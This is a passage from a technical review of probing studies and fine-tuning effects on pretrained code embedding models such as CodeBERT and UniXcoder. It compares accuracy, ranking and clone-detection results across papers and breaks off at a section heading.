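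A second version, the variational code, directly adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The two versions gave similar results. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, an MLP scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity was negative. But the online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the description length was never shorter for the random tags.

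Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. When random weights replaced the trained ones in ELMo's context layers, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

### What probes find in code

Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, trained linear probes on 10,000 examples for each of four properties of Java code: the length of a snippet, the syntactic role of a token, the number of independent paths through the code, and whether a data type such as "int" was misspelled. The paper compared three code encoders with BERT, which was pretrained only on English text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

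| Model | Length (5 classes) | Syntactic role (20) | Paths (10) | Misspelled type (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| BERT | 76.05 | 89.90 | 42.65 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15 | 89.45 | 41.40 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35 | 92.55 | 40.80 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10 | 85.50 | 46.70 | 97.20 |

All four models score far above guessing, but the code models should be compared with BERT, which beats CodeBERT on three of the four tasks and trails the best code model by only 2.65 points on syntactic roles and 4.05 on paths. Karmakar and Robbes had expected larger margins and suspect that pretraining on code was less effective than its developers had assumed. The tasks may also be too easy. A token's identity reveals much of its syntactic role, since an opening bracket, for example, can play only a few, and any encoder that distinguishes tokens supplies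 that identity. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks expose this weakness, but Karmakar and Robbes did not run one.

Code pretraining helped most in detecting misspelled types. GraphCodeBERT did better with 100 labelled examples than BERT did with 10,000. Karmakar and Robbes call this a test of semantics, but a misspelled type name is mainly an unusual string of characters, and an encoder trained on millions of Java functions could detect it without representing what the program does.

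Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, used harder tasks and stronger baselines. They compared each probe with the best simple baseline they found, such as choosing the most frequent answer for a given token or training a linear classifier on word counts, rather than with random guessing. The probes clearly beat these baselines on syntax, variable scope and data flow. With CodeT5-base, a linear probe had an error rate of 1.4% on whether a variable had been declared, 4.6% on whether a variable had been replaced with the wrong one, and 16.1% on whether and how data flowed between two tokens. BERT did worse than the code models on all of these tasks, which suggests that code pretraining adds more than Karmakar and Robbes's tasks could show.

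Results differed on the task closest to program function, which was telling correct programs from wrong ones. For this task, Troshin and Chirkova collected 550 accepted and 384 rejected solutions to one Codeforces problem, which asks whether every character in a string has an equal neighbour. The probe on CodeT5-base misclassified 22.8% of the programs, compared with 41.1% for labelling every program correct. But a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, as did a probe on BERT, so the 77% accuracy with CodeT5-base is weak evidence that the encoder represents correctness. This result has limited bearing on POJ-104, where the task is to tell apart solutions to different problems rather than find bugs in solutions to one.

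The middle layers, roughly the fourth to the tenth, usually gave the best results. Zero-shot tests that use only the last layer may therefore miss information that is easier to recover a few layers earlier.

In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) avoided the objection about probes by training nothing after pretraining, so any ability they found must come from pretraining. They hid the comparison operator in a condition and had the encoder fill it in, as in pretraining. Then they swapped the two branches of the "if" statement, so that the program kept its meaning only if "==" became "!=". The models, including GraphCodeBERT, filled in both versions correctly in most cases. Renaming the local variables lowered accuracy by no more than about 4%. The test covers only a small piece of program meaning. Ahmed and colleagues also report that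 equivalent snippets had closer embeddings than non-equivalent ones that looked more alike, so embedding distance does not always follow surface similarity.

### Structure within a program

In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how much of a program's structure an MLP could recover from the vectors of the program's tokens. In separate tasks, the MLP predicted whether two pieces of code belong to the same part of the syntax tree, and whether one statement controls whether another runs, supplies data to it or comes directly before it in execution. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are zero for random guessing. Scores on the syntax task exceeded 0.70 in several layers of the four smaller models. CodeBERT scored above 0.60 on control and data dependencies, although its pretraining used neither. All the models scored lowest on execution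 order.

UniXcoder had the weakest results in Ma and colleagues' probing tests, especially after its seventh layer, but it was far better than CodeBERT at zero-shot search in Guo and colleagues' CodeNet test. Probe scores for the connections inside a program evidently do not predict how well cosine similarity matches whole programs. Ma and colleagues suggest that UniXcoder's extra pretraining tasks interfere with the structure they probed for. Their probe was an MLP with a trained attention layer, which is flexible enough to learn some of that structure itself, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute scores. CodeLlama and StarCoder showed no clear advantage despite having billions of parameters.

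Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They used DirectProbe, which clusters vectors instead of training a classifier. It groups the vectors from a training set so that each cluster holds a single label, then checks whether new vectors fall into a cluster with the right label. Each vector represented a pair of tokens from a Python function. One task was to predict the distance between the two tokens in the syntax tree, from two to six steps. For example, "if" and "a" are two steps apart in "if a:" and three in "if a == b:".

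GraphCodeBERT's accuracy fell from 84% at two steps to 57% at six when a keyword was paired with any other token, and from 79% to 49% when it was paired with an identifier, such as a variable name. One of CodeBERT's attention maps showed a similar weakness, linking the keyword "if" to the operator "is" but not to the variable being tested. Anand and colleagues conclude that the models fail to encode relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers, and so cannot follow which path a program will take.

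Anand and colleagues conclude more than their results support. Guessing among five distances would be right 20% of the time, so 49% accuracy shows that the information is hard to recover, not that it is missing. They also argue that linear probes are inadequate for code models because DirectProbe needed more clusters than there were labels, which indicates non-linear encoding. This holds for most of their results, but for distances between keywords and identifiers, DirectProbe needed exactly five clusters for five labels on four of the eight models in their table, which indicates linear encoding by the same criterion.

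They found that further training made the relations harder to recover. The clearest case is the 220-million-parameter CodeT5+, which also comes in a version for retrieval and summarisation. Accuracy on the distance between keywords and identifiers was 52–82% for the ordinary version and 41–65% for the retrieval version. Troshin and Chirkova saw the same tendency with linear probes on PLBART, a code model with an encoder and a decoder. Fine-tuning it to detect clones or defects lost the most information about syntax and variables, while fine-tuning it to translate Python into Java lost almost none. Detecting clones does not require information about whether a variable is in scope, so this loss need not make the model worse at that task.

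### Fourteen encoders, probed and ranked

These studies probed encoders but did not test how well the same embeddings rank programs. *Lost in the Latent Space* reports both probing and ranking results for 14 frozen models released between 2022 and 2025, four of them specialised for code. It covers two properties, what a program does and who wrote it.

To probe for program function, the researchers used 3,712 Codeforces problems with one solution each in C++, Java and Python. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer to predict which of 37 algorithm tags, such as "greedy" or "dynamic programming", applied to each program. They put all the solutions to a problem in the same split, so the test problems did not appear in training. To probe for authorship, they used Google Code Jam submissions by the 50 most prolific authors in each language and trained a probe of the same design to predict who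 wrote each submission.

The ranking tests used cosine similarity with no training. In the function test, each program served as a query for solutions to the same problem in the other two languages. In the author test, it served as a query for other programs by the same person in the same language. For both tests, the table gives the share of queries with a right answer in the top ten. It also gives the probes' F1 scores, averaged over the three languages.

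| Encoder | Tag probe, F1 | Author probe, F1 | Same function in top ten | Same author in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Large | 0.52 | 0.92 | 86.5% | 60.1% |
| CodeR | 0.52 | 0.84 | 99.6% | 48.1% |
| Voyage-Code-3 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 98.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 99.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 99.1% | 32.3% |
| Jina-Code-1.5B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 98.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.45 | 0.62 | 94.2% | 41.3% |
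| Llama-Embed-8B | 0.45 | 0.97 | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 50.4% | 93.3% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 0.98 | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.40 | 0.95 | 17.6% | 95.2% |
| UniXcoder | 0.39 | 0.87 | 12.6% | 88.8% |
| E5-Base | 0.37 | 0.90 | 14.7% | 93.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 18.4% | 95.7% |

In the ranking tests, function and authorship scores are strongly negatively correlated across the 14 encoders (−0.932). Under probes, the correlation is only −0.473. The researchers describe both results as a fundamental trade-off and infer that optimising an encoder for one property compromises the other, but the probe results are weak support for that. With 14 encoders, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and three of the encoders are different sizes of the same model, so the 14 are not fully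 independent. The three encoders that score highest on the tag probe also score 0.81 or higher on the author probe, so an embedding can evidently make both properties available to an MLP.

It is harder for both properties to determine which embeddings lie close together. In the earlier toy case, a probe could recover both style and function, but cosine similarity mostly reflected whichever coordinate was longer. CodeR and Voyage-Code-3 look like encoders with a short style coordinate. Probes trained on their embeddings identify authors well, but more than half of the searches for code by the same author fail.

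Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-Embed-8B show the difference most clearly. Their tag probes score the same to two decimals, but Qwen3-0.6B finds the same function in another language for 94.2% of queries and Llama-Embed-8B for 14.2%. Researchers with only the ranking scores might conclude that Llama-Embed-8B represents almost nothing about what programs do. From the probe scores alone, they would expect the two encoders to search equally well.

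### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

To see which details move an embedding, the researchers rewrote short programs without changing their behaviour. They started with 100 functions in each of the three languages and had GPT-5.4 make five kinds of change, each at three strengths. The first four kinds altered data and declarations, loops and branches, the division into helper functions, and names and layout. The fifth added code that has no effect. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it passed 100 tests and Claude Opus 4.5 confirmed it, and they inspected a fifth of those by hand. This left 4,500 pairs. They measured the shift in the embedding as 100 × (1 − cosine), where zero means no movement.

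Rewriting loops and branches moved the embeddings least in all 14 models. Adding useless code or dividing the program differently generally moved them most. With the strongest rewrites, UniXcoder's embeddings shifted by 16.7 for loops and branches, 37.1 for helper functions and 45.3 for useless code. At 45.3, the cosine similarity between a program and its padded copy was only about 0.55. For Voyage-Code-3, the same three shifts were 2.9, 5.4 and 8.9.

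The researchers take this as a geometric explanation for the ranking results because encoders that search well by function shifted less on average, but there are large exceptions. When useless code was added, CodeR shifted by 22.1 and Jina-Code-1.5B by 27.2, yet both find the same function for more than 98% of queries. E5-Base shifted by only 9.6 but finds it for 14.7%.

Raw shifts are hard to compare between encoders because each encoder's cosines cover a different range. For ada-002, whose cosines are nearly all high, a shift of 6 may leave the rewritten program farther from the original than many other programs are. In an encoder that spreads programs widely, the rewritten program may still be the closest one to the original after a shift of 20. Dividing each shift by the average distance between unrelated programs would make the comparison fairer.

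### What the two kinds of score leave open

UniXcoder has the lowest function score in the ranking test, at 12.6%, but its tag probe reaches 0.39. Its embeddings may contain information about function that cosine similarity misses, but these two figures do not establish that, partly because *Lost in the Latent Space* gives no chance baselines for either kind of test.

In the rankings, a function query has two right answers among 7,424 candidates, so a random order would put one in the top ten for about 0.27% of queries. An author query has many more right answers, roughly one candidate in 50, which makes chance 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. UniXcoder's 12.6% on functions is about 47 times chance, while its 88.8% on authors is about five times chance. Its embeddings still reflect authorship more strongly than function, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw percentages. Qwen3-8B,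 at the other end of the table, scores 32.3% on authors, which is less than twice chance.

The paper does not report how common each tag is, so the chance level for the tag probe is unknown and could be high. If every problem had two tags and 40% of problems had the tag "greedy", a probe that always answered "greedy" would score an F1 of 0.67 on those problems and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.27. UniXcoder's 0.39 might be well above the score of such a probe or only slightly above it. The author probes are more clearly above chance, since guessing among 50 people would score about 0.02 and the weakest author probe in the study scored 0.417.

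A control task would not settle the matter, because Hewitt and Liang's version relies on the same words occurring in training and test data, which lets a probe memorise their random tags. When the test problems are all new, no probe could predict their random tags better than chance. More useful baselines would be a classifier on word counts, as Troshin and Chirkova used, and the same probe on an untrained encoder. Either might predict algorithm tags quite well, because programs for graph problems, for instance, often have variables named after nodes and edges.

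The probes and rankings also test different things. Algorithm tags are broad, so an encoder could separate dynamic programming from graph search even if it couldn't tell two graph problems apart. The researchers trained a separate probe for each language, while the function search always crossed languages. Crossing languages probably explains only part of UniXcoder's low score, since its CodeNet results were not much worse across languages than within one. The author search stayed within one language and needed only one match among many, which is easy if a contestant begins every submission with the same template.

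A direct comparison would keep the property, programs and languages the same and change only the readout. One could rank solutions to new problems with and without a trained linear map like the one Shi and colleagues used on POJ-104. If the map raised UniXcoder's 12.6% substantially, but helped the same network with random weights much less, that would be good evidence that pretraining had encoded what programs do in a form that plain cosine similarity cannot use.

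## What fine-tuning changes and what pretraining contributed

Fine-tuning raises UniXcoder's POJ-104 score from 29.9 to about 90.5. Pretraining may have already taught the network to compute what distinguishes one exercise from another, with fine-tuning only rearranging the embeddings so that cosine similarity reflects it. Or the network may learn the distinction from the labels during fine-tuning. Different programs have different embeddings even before fine-tuning, so the information is present in either case. The two explanations differ on how much of it the pretrained network already extracts.

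If fine-tuning mainly rearranges information that the pretrained encoder already represents, a simple readout trained on the frozen vectors should score almost as well as the fine-tuned encoder. Training a small part of the network near the output should be enough, and a network without the pretraining should do much worse after the same fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mainly adds new information, a simple readout should do little better on the pretrained network's vectors than on an untrained network's. Fine-tuning should have to change layers throughout the network, and a network trained from random weights on the same labels should score close to the pretrained one after fine-tuning. Both processes can contribute to the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned scores, in proportions that may differ between encoders.

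### A linear map on frozen vectors

Shi and colleagues tested UniXcoder's frozen vectors with four probing tasks. In the lexical task, a linear classifier decides whether each token is an identifier, keyword, operator, number or string. In the syntactic task, it decides whether a syntax tree, stripped of names and values, belongs to a given piece of code. The structural task is to predict cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program's flow graph. The semantic task trains a linear map to bring POJ-104 solutions to the same problem close together, then ranks programs by the distances between their mapped vectors.

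Each probe's input is a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers. Training adjusts these weights and the probe but leaves the encoder frozen. Shi and colleagues ran the same tasks on random representations and on UniXcoder after fine-tuning it for text-to-code search in Python. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for POJ-104, where they are mean average precision.

| Task | Random | Pretrained | Fine-tuned for code search |
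|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical (token type) | 76.14 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
| Syntactic (matching tree) | 64.70 | 95.60 | 95.10 |
| Semantic (POJ-104) | 46.10 | 73.25 | 71.55 |
| Structural (complexity) | 34.80 | 89.80 | 62.20 |

The random representations probably come from an untrained copy of the network, because vectors of pure noise would give a POJ-104 score close to chance, far below 46.10.

With the linear map, UniXcoder scores 73.25, between the zero-shot 29.9 and the fine-tuned 90.64 that Li and colleagues list. The map closes about 71% of the gap while the encoder's weights stay fixed, which favours the view that fine-tuning rearranges information the encoder already has. But an untrained network with its own linear map reaches 46.10, more than pretrained UniXcoder scores with plain cosine similarity. A linear map can evidently learn a good deal about the exercises from labels even without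 pretrained vectors, perhaps by picking up which tokens are typical of which kind of problem. The 27-point difference between the two networks with the same kind of readout is therefore the better measure of what pretraining contributed.

These figures aren't exactly comparable. If Shi and colleagues computed mean average precision over the full ranking, their scores are higher than MAP@R would be. In that case, the zero-shot score of 42.08 that Lin and colleagues found for UniXcoder might be the better starting point, and the map would close roughly two thirds of the gap. The map also has access to all the layers, while the zero-shot score uses only the last. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between the layers' contributions to the POJ-104 task, so part of the rise may come from the earlier layers' vectors, which the zero-shot test doesn't use.

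The remaining 17 points, from 73.25 to about 90.5, required changes to the encoder. They could come from new learning or from knowledge that the frozen network held in a form no linear map can use. The scores can't distinguish between the two. CodeBERT has a much larger gap than UniXcoder, and its embeddings may need more than a linear map, so UniXcoder's 71% can't be assumed to apply to CodeBERT.

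Fine-tuning for code search slightly lowered the linear map's POJ-104 score, to 71.55, even though it had trained the network to match functions with descriptions of what they do. The largest loss was in predicting complexity, where the network lost about half of its pretrained advantage over the random representations. Shi and colleagues suggest that code search has little use for complexity. The complexity probe relied mainly on the last layer, which fine-tuning changes most.

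### Which layers change

Shi and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to see which layers fine-tuning changes. They ran 5,000 pieces of code through UniXcoder before and after fine-tuning, averaged the token vectors at each layer, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of programs. The correlation between the cosines before and after fine-tuning measures how well a layer preserved its arrangement of programs. They repeated this for code search, clone detection on BigCloneBench, code summarization, code generation from a description, and line completion.

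On all five tasks, the correlation was at least 0.95 in the lowest five layers and above 0.8 in the lowest nine. Only the top two layers changed greatly. In the top layer, the correlation was 0.5 or less for every task except line completion, which resembles the token prediction task that layer was pretrained on.

But a high correlation can hide an important change. Suppose again that an encoder turns each program into (5s, f), where s is its style and f its function, and that training replaces f with an unrelated property g. The embedding no longer encodes function, but its cosines before and after training correlate at 625/626, or 0.998, because style dominates both sets. The similarity scores therefore show that fine-tuning changed the main features of the lower layers very little. They don't rule out changes to weaker features, and function may be one of these in a pretrained encoder.

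In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) combined the same analysis with probes, which can pick up weak features. They fine-tuned BERT on three language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and parsing the grammar of a sentence. Linguistic knowledge largely survived fine-tuning. A probe for parts of speech scored 97.5 on pretrained BERT, at least 96.0 after each kind of fine-tuning, and 83.9 on an untrained network. A probe for semantic relations between words scored 79.5 on pretrained BERT, at least 77.0 after fine-tuning, and 39.0 on the untrained network.

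Fine-tuning changed more layers for some tasks than for others. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even the second-to-last layer kept a similarity of 0.84, and freezing all but the top two layers reduced accuracy only slightly. Fine-tuning on parsing changed the network from the fourth or fifth layer upwards, and freezing layers hurt performance most on this task. This is surprising, because probes recover a lot of grammar from frozen BERT. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a parse tree takes several further layers of processing. A good probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that shallow fine-tuning will be enough.

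### Training only the top of the network

Freezing the lower layers directly tests whether changes in the upper layers are enough. Shi and colleagues froze UniXcoder's input vectors and lowest K layers, then fine-tuned the rest, a method they call Telly. The table shows some of their results. The counts of trained parameters are for code search, and clone detection needs about a million more for its classifier.

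| Trained part | Parameters (millions) | Code search, MRR | Clone detection, F1 | Summaries, BLEU | Code generation, BLEU | Line completion, edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 125.9 | 0.720 | 0.95 | 19.15 | 33.82 | 51.92 |
| Top 7 layers | 49.6 | 0.726 | 0.95 | 19.18 | 34.36 | 51.66 |
| Top 3 layers | 21.3 | 0.718 | 0.93 | 19.18 | 31.33 | 51.13 |
| Top layer only | 7.1 | 0.694 | 0.94 | 19.10 | 27.71 | 49.49 |

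(BLEU measures overlap with a reference text, and edit similarity compares the predicted line with the real one.)

Training only the top layer, with 6% of the parameters, keeps 96% of the code search score and cuts the training time from over two and a half hours to 19 minutes. The top layer works only from the output of the eleven frozen layers, so those layers must already do most of the processing needed to match queries with functions. Code generation is the exception, with a fall of 18%. Freezing only the lowest five layers slightly improved some scores, which Shi and colleagues tentatively attribute to less overfitting.

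This supports rearrangement, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. A Transformer layer has its own attention and can learn much more than a linear map, and the Python code search data contain about 251,000 labelled pairs to train it on. Shi and colleagues also did not test a trained top layer on eleven frozen layers with random weights. If that network did nearly as well, what the frozen layers learned in pretraining would explain little of the result.

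Adapters reduce the trained part further. They are small modules that developers add to a pretrained network and train while the original weights stay fixed. Shi and colleagues cite work by Houlsby and colleagues in which adapters with about a hundredth of the parameters nearly matched full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues similarly updated only small added matrices when they briefly trained code generators to produce embeddings, using contrastive learning. The linear map for POJ-104 can be seen as a minimal adapter placed after the network. If it keeps all 768 dimensions, it has less than half a per cent as many parameters as UniXcoder.

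There is less evidence on how few labels are enough. In *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CodeBERT for clone detection on a random 10% of the training data, plus extra programs made by rewriting the originals. CodeBERT then outperformed GraphCodeBERT fine-tuned in the ordinary way on all of the data. The saving may be smaller than it sounds, because 10% is still about 90,000 labelled pairs, as many as the standard recipe uses.

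### How fine-tuning moves labelled points

Following the vectors of each label shows rearrangement more directly. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) does this for five sizes of BERT, using DirectProbe, the clustering method that Anand and colleagues applied to code models. As before, one cluster per label means that a linear classifier can separate the labels.

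In the smallest BERT, the words of each part of speech were scattered over 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. Yet the accuracy of a two-layer probe rose only from 90.76% to 91.67%. Fine-tuning had substantially rearranged the vectors but barely changed what a flexible probe could recover from them. With an encoder like this, scores before and after fine-tuning would differ greatly if they were based on distances between vectors, but very little if they came from the probe.

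The results differed for classifying whole questions into 50 types, the only task in the study that, like POJ-104, needs one vector for the entire input. In the smallest BERT, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters from 399 to 51, but it also raised the probe's accuracy from 68.12% to 84.04%. In the standard-size BERT, accuracy rose from 85.24% to 90.36%. The label came from the special first token, which Li and colleagues also used for CodeBERT, and fine-tuning may have taught attention to collect information there that had been spread over the other tokens. That information would be new to the first token's embedding, but the network as a whole may have gained only a new way to combine what the token vectors already held.

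Fine-tuning also pushed the labels' clusters further apart where a linear classifier could already separate them. The clusters largely kept their relative positions, and the distances between them before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5, even in the higher layers. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that wider spaces between clusters help with new examples because they leave room for more classifiers that fit the data.

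Fine-tuning a model to separate some labels can make others harder to distinguish. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech, a task that gives all prepositions the same label. The accuracy of a probe that distinguished 40 functions of prepositions then fell from 87.75% to 83.24%, while fine-tuning on a related preposition task raised it to 88.53%. In one case, fine-tuning a smaller model on preposition functions lowered its accuracy on that same task from 86.26% to 85.08%. That model also had the greatest mismatch between the layouts of its training and test vectors, though a single case doesn't establish the cause.

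### When fine-tuning distorts good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory of how full fine-tuning can do harm when test data differ from training data. It compares full fine-tuning with training only a linear readout on frozen vectors. The theory uses a network simple enough to analyze exactly, f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B is the encoder and v is the readout. B starts at its pretrained value, while v starts at zero or at random.

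Suppose, for example, that the right answer is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and pretraining has produced the feature 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Multiplying this feature by 5 gives the right answer. If x₂ is zero in every training example, a linear readout on the frozen feature still learns the factor 5 from x₁, so it is right for all inputs.

Full fine-tuning changes the feature and the readout together. Starting from a readout of zero, it increases both the readout and the feature's first coefficient until their product is 3. The second coefficient stays at 0.8 because no training example involves x₂. With very small training steps, the result is about 1.68 × (1.78x₁ + 0.8x₂), or 3x₁ + 1.34x₂. The network fits the training data exactly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.34 instead of 4. Although the labels were correct for x₁, training on them changed the ratio between the feature's two coefficients, which pretraining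 had got right.

Kumar and colleagues prove that when the pretrained features are perfect and the test data include directions missing from the training data, full fine-tuning has a positive error throughout training, while the linear readout has none. Stopping early therefore cannot remove the error. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than the linear readout on data like the training data, because it can correct the features.

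Their experiments with image classifiers fit the theory. Averaged over six data sets, fine-tuning reached 85.1% on images like those in training, and the linear readout reached 82.9%. On ten shifted test sets, such as photographs and paintings for a network trained on sketches, fine-tuning fell to 59.3%, while the linear readout fell only to 66.2%. The remedy is to train the linear readout first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the readout would start at 5 and the error would already be zero, so fine-tuning would not change the feature. This two-step method scored 85.7% on images like those in training and 68.9% on the shifted test sets, better than either method alone in both cases.

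The theory only partly applies to code encoders. The distortion comes from a readout that is untrained when fine-tuning begins, like the BigCloneBench classifier. A cosine or inner-product readout, the usual choice for POJ-104, has no weights to train. The advantage of a linear readout also depends on good features and a large distribution shift. On POJ-104, fine-tuned UniXcoder scores about 17 points higher than the linear map, even though the test problems are new. This would be expected if the frozen features are far from perfect and exercises from one teaching website differ too little for distortion to outweigh the benefit of fine-tuning. Clones of unseen functionality can be a harder case.

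Merchant and colleagues found a related asymmetry in BERT. Fine-tuning changed the vectors of text from the task's data much more than those of ordinary Wikipedia sentences, which stayed close to their pretrained values. Fine-tuning can therefore thoroughly change how an encoder represents programs like those in the fine-tuning data while leaving its representations of other programs mostly unchanged.

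### Why the gap cannot credit pretraining

Good pretraining can raise the zero-shot score as well as the fine-tuned one, so a large gap between them doesn't necessarily show that the model learned a lot in pretraining that fine-tuning then made usable. An encoder whose pretraining had already arranged programs perfectly would have no gap. UniXcoder scores higher than CodeBERT both before and after fine-tuning, yet its gap on POJ-104 is about 20 points smaller.

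Finding out what pretraining contributed to the fine-tuned score requires changing the pretraining while keeping the fine-tuning the same. Guo and colleagues report scores for RoBERTa, a text encoder pretrained by masked-token prediction, alongside those of the code encoders. All scores in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100 and were measured after fine-tuning on the task. CosQA is a code search test with queries from Microsoft's search engine.

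| Test | RoBERTa (text) | CodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| POJ-104, MAP@R | 76.67 | 82.67 | 90.52 |
| BigCloneBench, F1 | 91.3 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
| CodeSearchNet, MRR | 61.7 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| CosQA, MRR | 60.3 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| AdvTest, MRR | 18.3 | 27.2 | 41.3 |

CodeBERT gains 80 points from fine-tuning on POJ-104, but it ends only 6 points above fine-tuned RoBERTa, which was pretrained on text. If frozen RoBERTa also scores close to zero, it gains about 75 points from fine-tuning without any pretraining aimed at code. Pretraining on code does help, since CodeBERT closes 26% of the gap between RoBERTa's score and 100, and UniXcoder closes 59%. (UniXcoder would still be ahead without its contrastive training, at 87.83.) But a text encoder can learn from the same labels to do most of what fine-tuned CodeBERT can do on this test.

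Code pretraining helps most on AdvTest, which replaces names in the code with placeholders. UniXcoder scores more than twice as high as RoBERTa there. On ordinary code search, a text encoder like RoBERTa can match the word "sort" in a query with a function called sort_list, so it needs to know less about code.

Changes to the fine-tuning can matter as much as the choice of encoder. Wang and colleagues rewrote the training programs without changing what they do, for instance by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, and presented them in order of difficulty. At test time they averaged results over the original program and three rewritten copies. With this method, RoBERTa beat ordinarily fine-tuned CodeBERT by 3.88 points on POJ-104. They conclude that text models without heavy pretraining on code can easily outperform code models.

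That comparison gives only one side the better fine-tuning. The same method, applied to the code encoders, beat the previous best result by 10.24 points. If that earlier result was at least as good as CodeBERT's, the best code encoder still led RoBERTa by at least 6 points when both had the improved fine-tuning, about the same gap as in Guo and colleagues' table. The gains from better fine-tuning and from pretraining on code therefore seem to add up.

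RoBERTa is only a partial control, because pretraining on text may teach a network skills that also help with code, such as keeping track of repeated names. Comparison with an untrained network isolates the effect of pretraining as a whole. In *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020) included an untrained network in a zero-shot test on 274 JavaScript solutions to 33 programming problems. They used the cosine similarity of frozen embeddings to tell pairs of programs that solve the same problem from pairs that don't, and measured the AUC, for which chance is 50%.

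| Method | AUC, original programs | AUC, after adversarial edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance between texts | 69.55 | 31.63 |
| Untrained Transformer | 72.31 | 22.72 |
| Masked-token pretraining | 74.04 | 25.83 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 75.73 | 64.97 |

Masked-token pretraining on 1.8 million JavaScript functions raised the AUC by less than two points over random weights. The untrained network presumably does well because programs that share many tokens get similar embeddings even when the weights are random. The right-hand column supports this explanation. For each program, Jain and colleagues picked the most damaging of four rewrites that preserved its behaviour, and every method except contrastive pretraining fell far below chance. Their contrastive pretraining used pairs of equivalent programs produced by a compiler, which trained the network to ignore such edits. The Transformer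 had only 23 million parameters, and larger encoders may gain more from masked-token pretraining.

An untrained network provides a baseline for cosine similarity in Jain and colleagues' test, and for a linear map in Shi and colleagues' 46.10 on POJ-104. Neither study fully fine-tuned an untrained network on POJ-104, which is the control needed to interpret CodeBERT's 82.67. For code search, Salza, Schwizer and Gu's *On the Effectiveness of Transfer Learning for Code Search* (2021) compared models with and without pretraining after training both on question titles and code answers from Stack Overflow, and the pretrained models were consistently better. *Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model* (2024) reports that fine-tuned scores on POJ-104 and CodeSearchNet rose with the amount of pretraining data, which the fine-tuning labels alone cannot explain.

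Salza and colleagues found pretraining particularly effective when there was little data for fine-tuning. POJ-104 has 32,000 labelled programs, enough for RoBERTa to learn much of what it missed by not pretraining on code. The 6-point gap between RoBERTa and CodeBERT may therefore understate how much code pretraining helps someone with only a few hundred labelled programs.

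## Whether the gain carries over to new problems

Fine-tuning can raise a score because the network learns to compare what programs do, or because it learns to recognise the tasks in the training data. Suppose the labelled pairs cover only copying files, hashing text and connecting to servers. A network that learns to recognise those three tasks, and labels two programs as clones when they share one, will do well on new programs for the same tasks. It has no basis for comparing two sorting functions, but a network that has learned a general comparison does, so only a test on new tasks can distinguish the two networks.

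*Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano et al., 2025) calls a functionality unseen if nobody has explicitly taught the model to detect its clones. Programs that implement it may still have been in the pretraining data. This definition suits a question about fine-tuning because it concerns only what the model learned from the labels.

### Two benchmarks, two ways of splitting

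Researchers usually split BigCloneBench at random, so the same functionalities appear in both the training and test sets. Kitsios and colleagues reviewed nine leading clone detectors and found that their developers had tested all nine on functionalities seen in training.

The POJ-104 retrieval test instead holds out whole problems, and the split sizes in TensorFlow's *code_x_glue_cc_clone_detection_poj104* fit the split by problem that Lu and colleagues describe. But in *NonMatchingSplitsSizesError from huggingface dataset for POJ-104*, the user bstee615 found 32,500 training programs in the Hugging Face copy instead of 32,000. The extra 500 could be a whole problem, so anyone repeating the experiment should check that it isn't one of the test problems. Clone-detection papers also use the collection as 50,000 labelled pairs, which they split at random.

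Memorised categories can't explain CodeBERT's 82.67 on the retrieval test. But the test problems come from the same teaching website as the training problems and use the same languages, so the score doesn't show how far the gain extends to other websites or languages.

### CodeBERT outside its training functionalities

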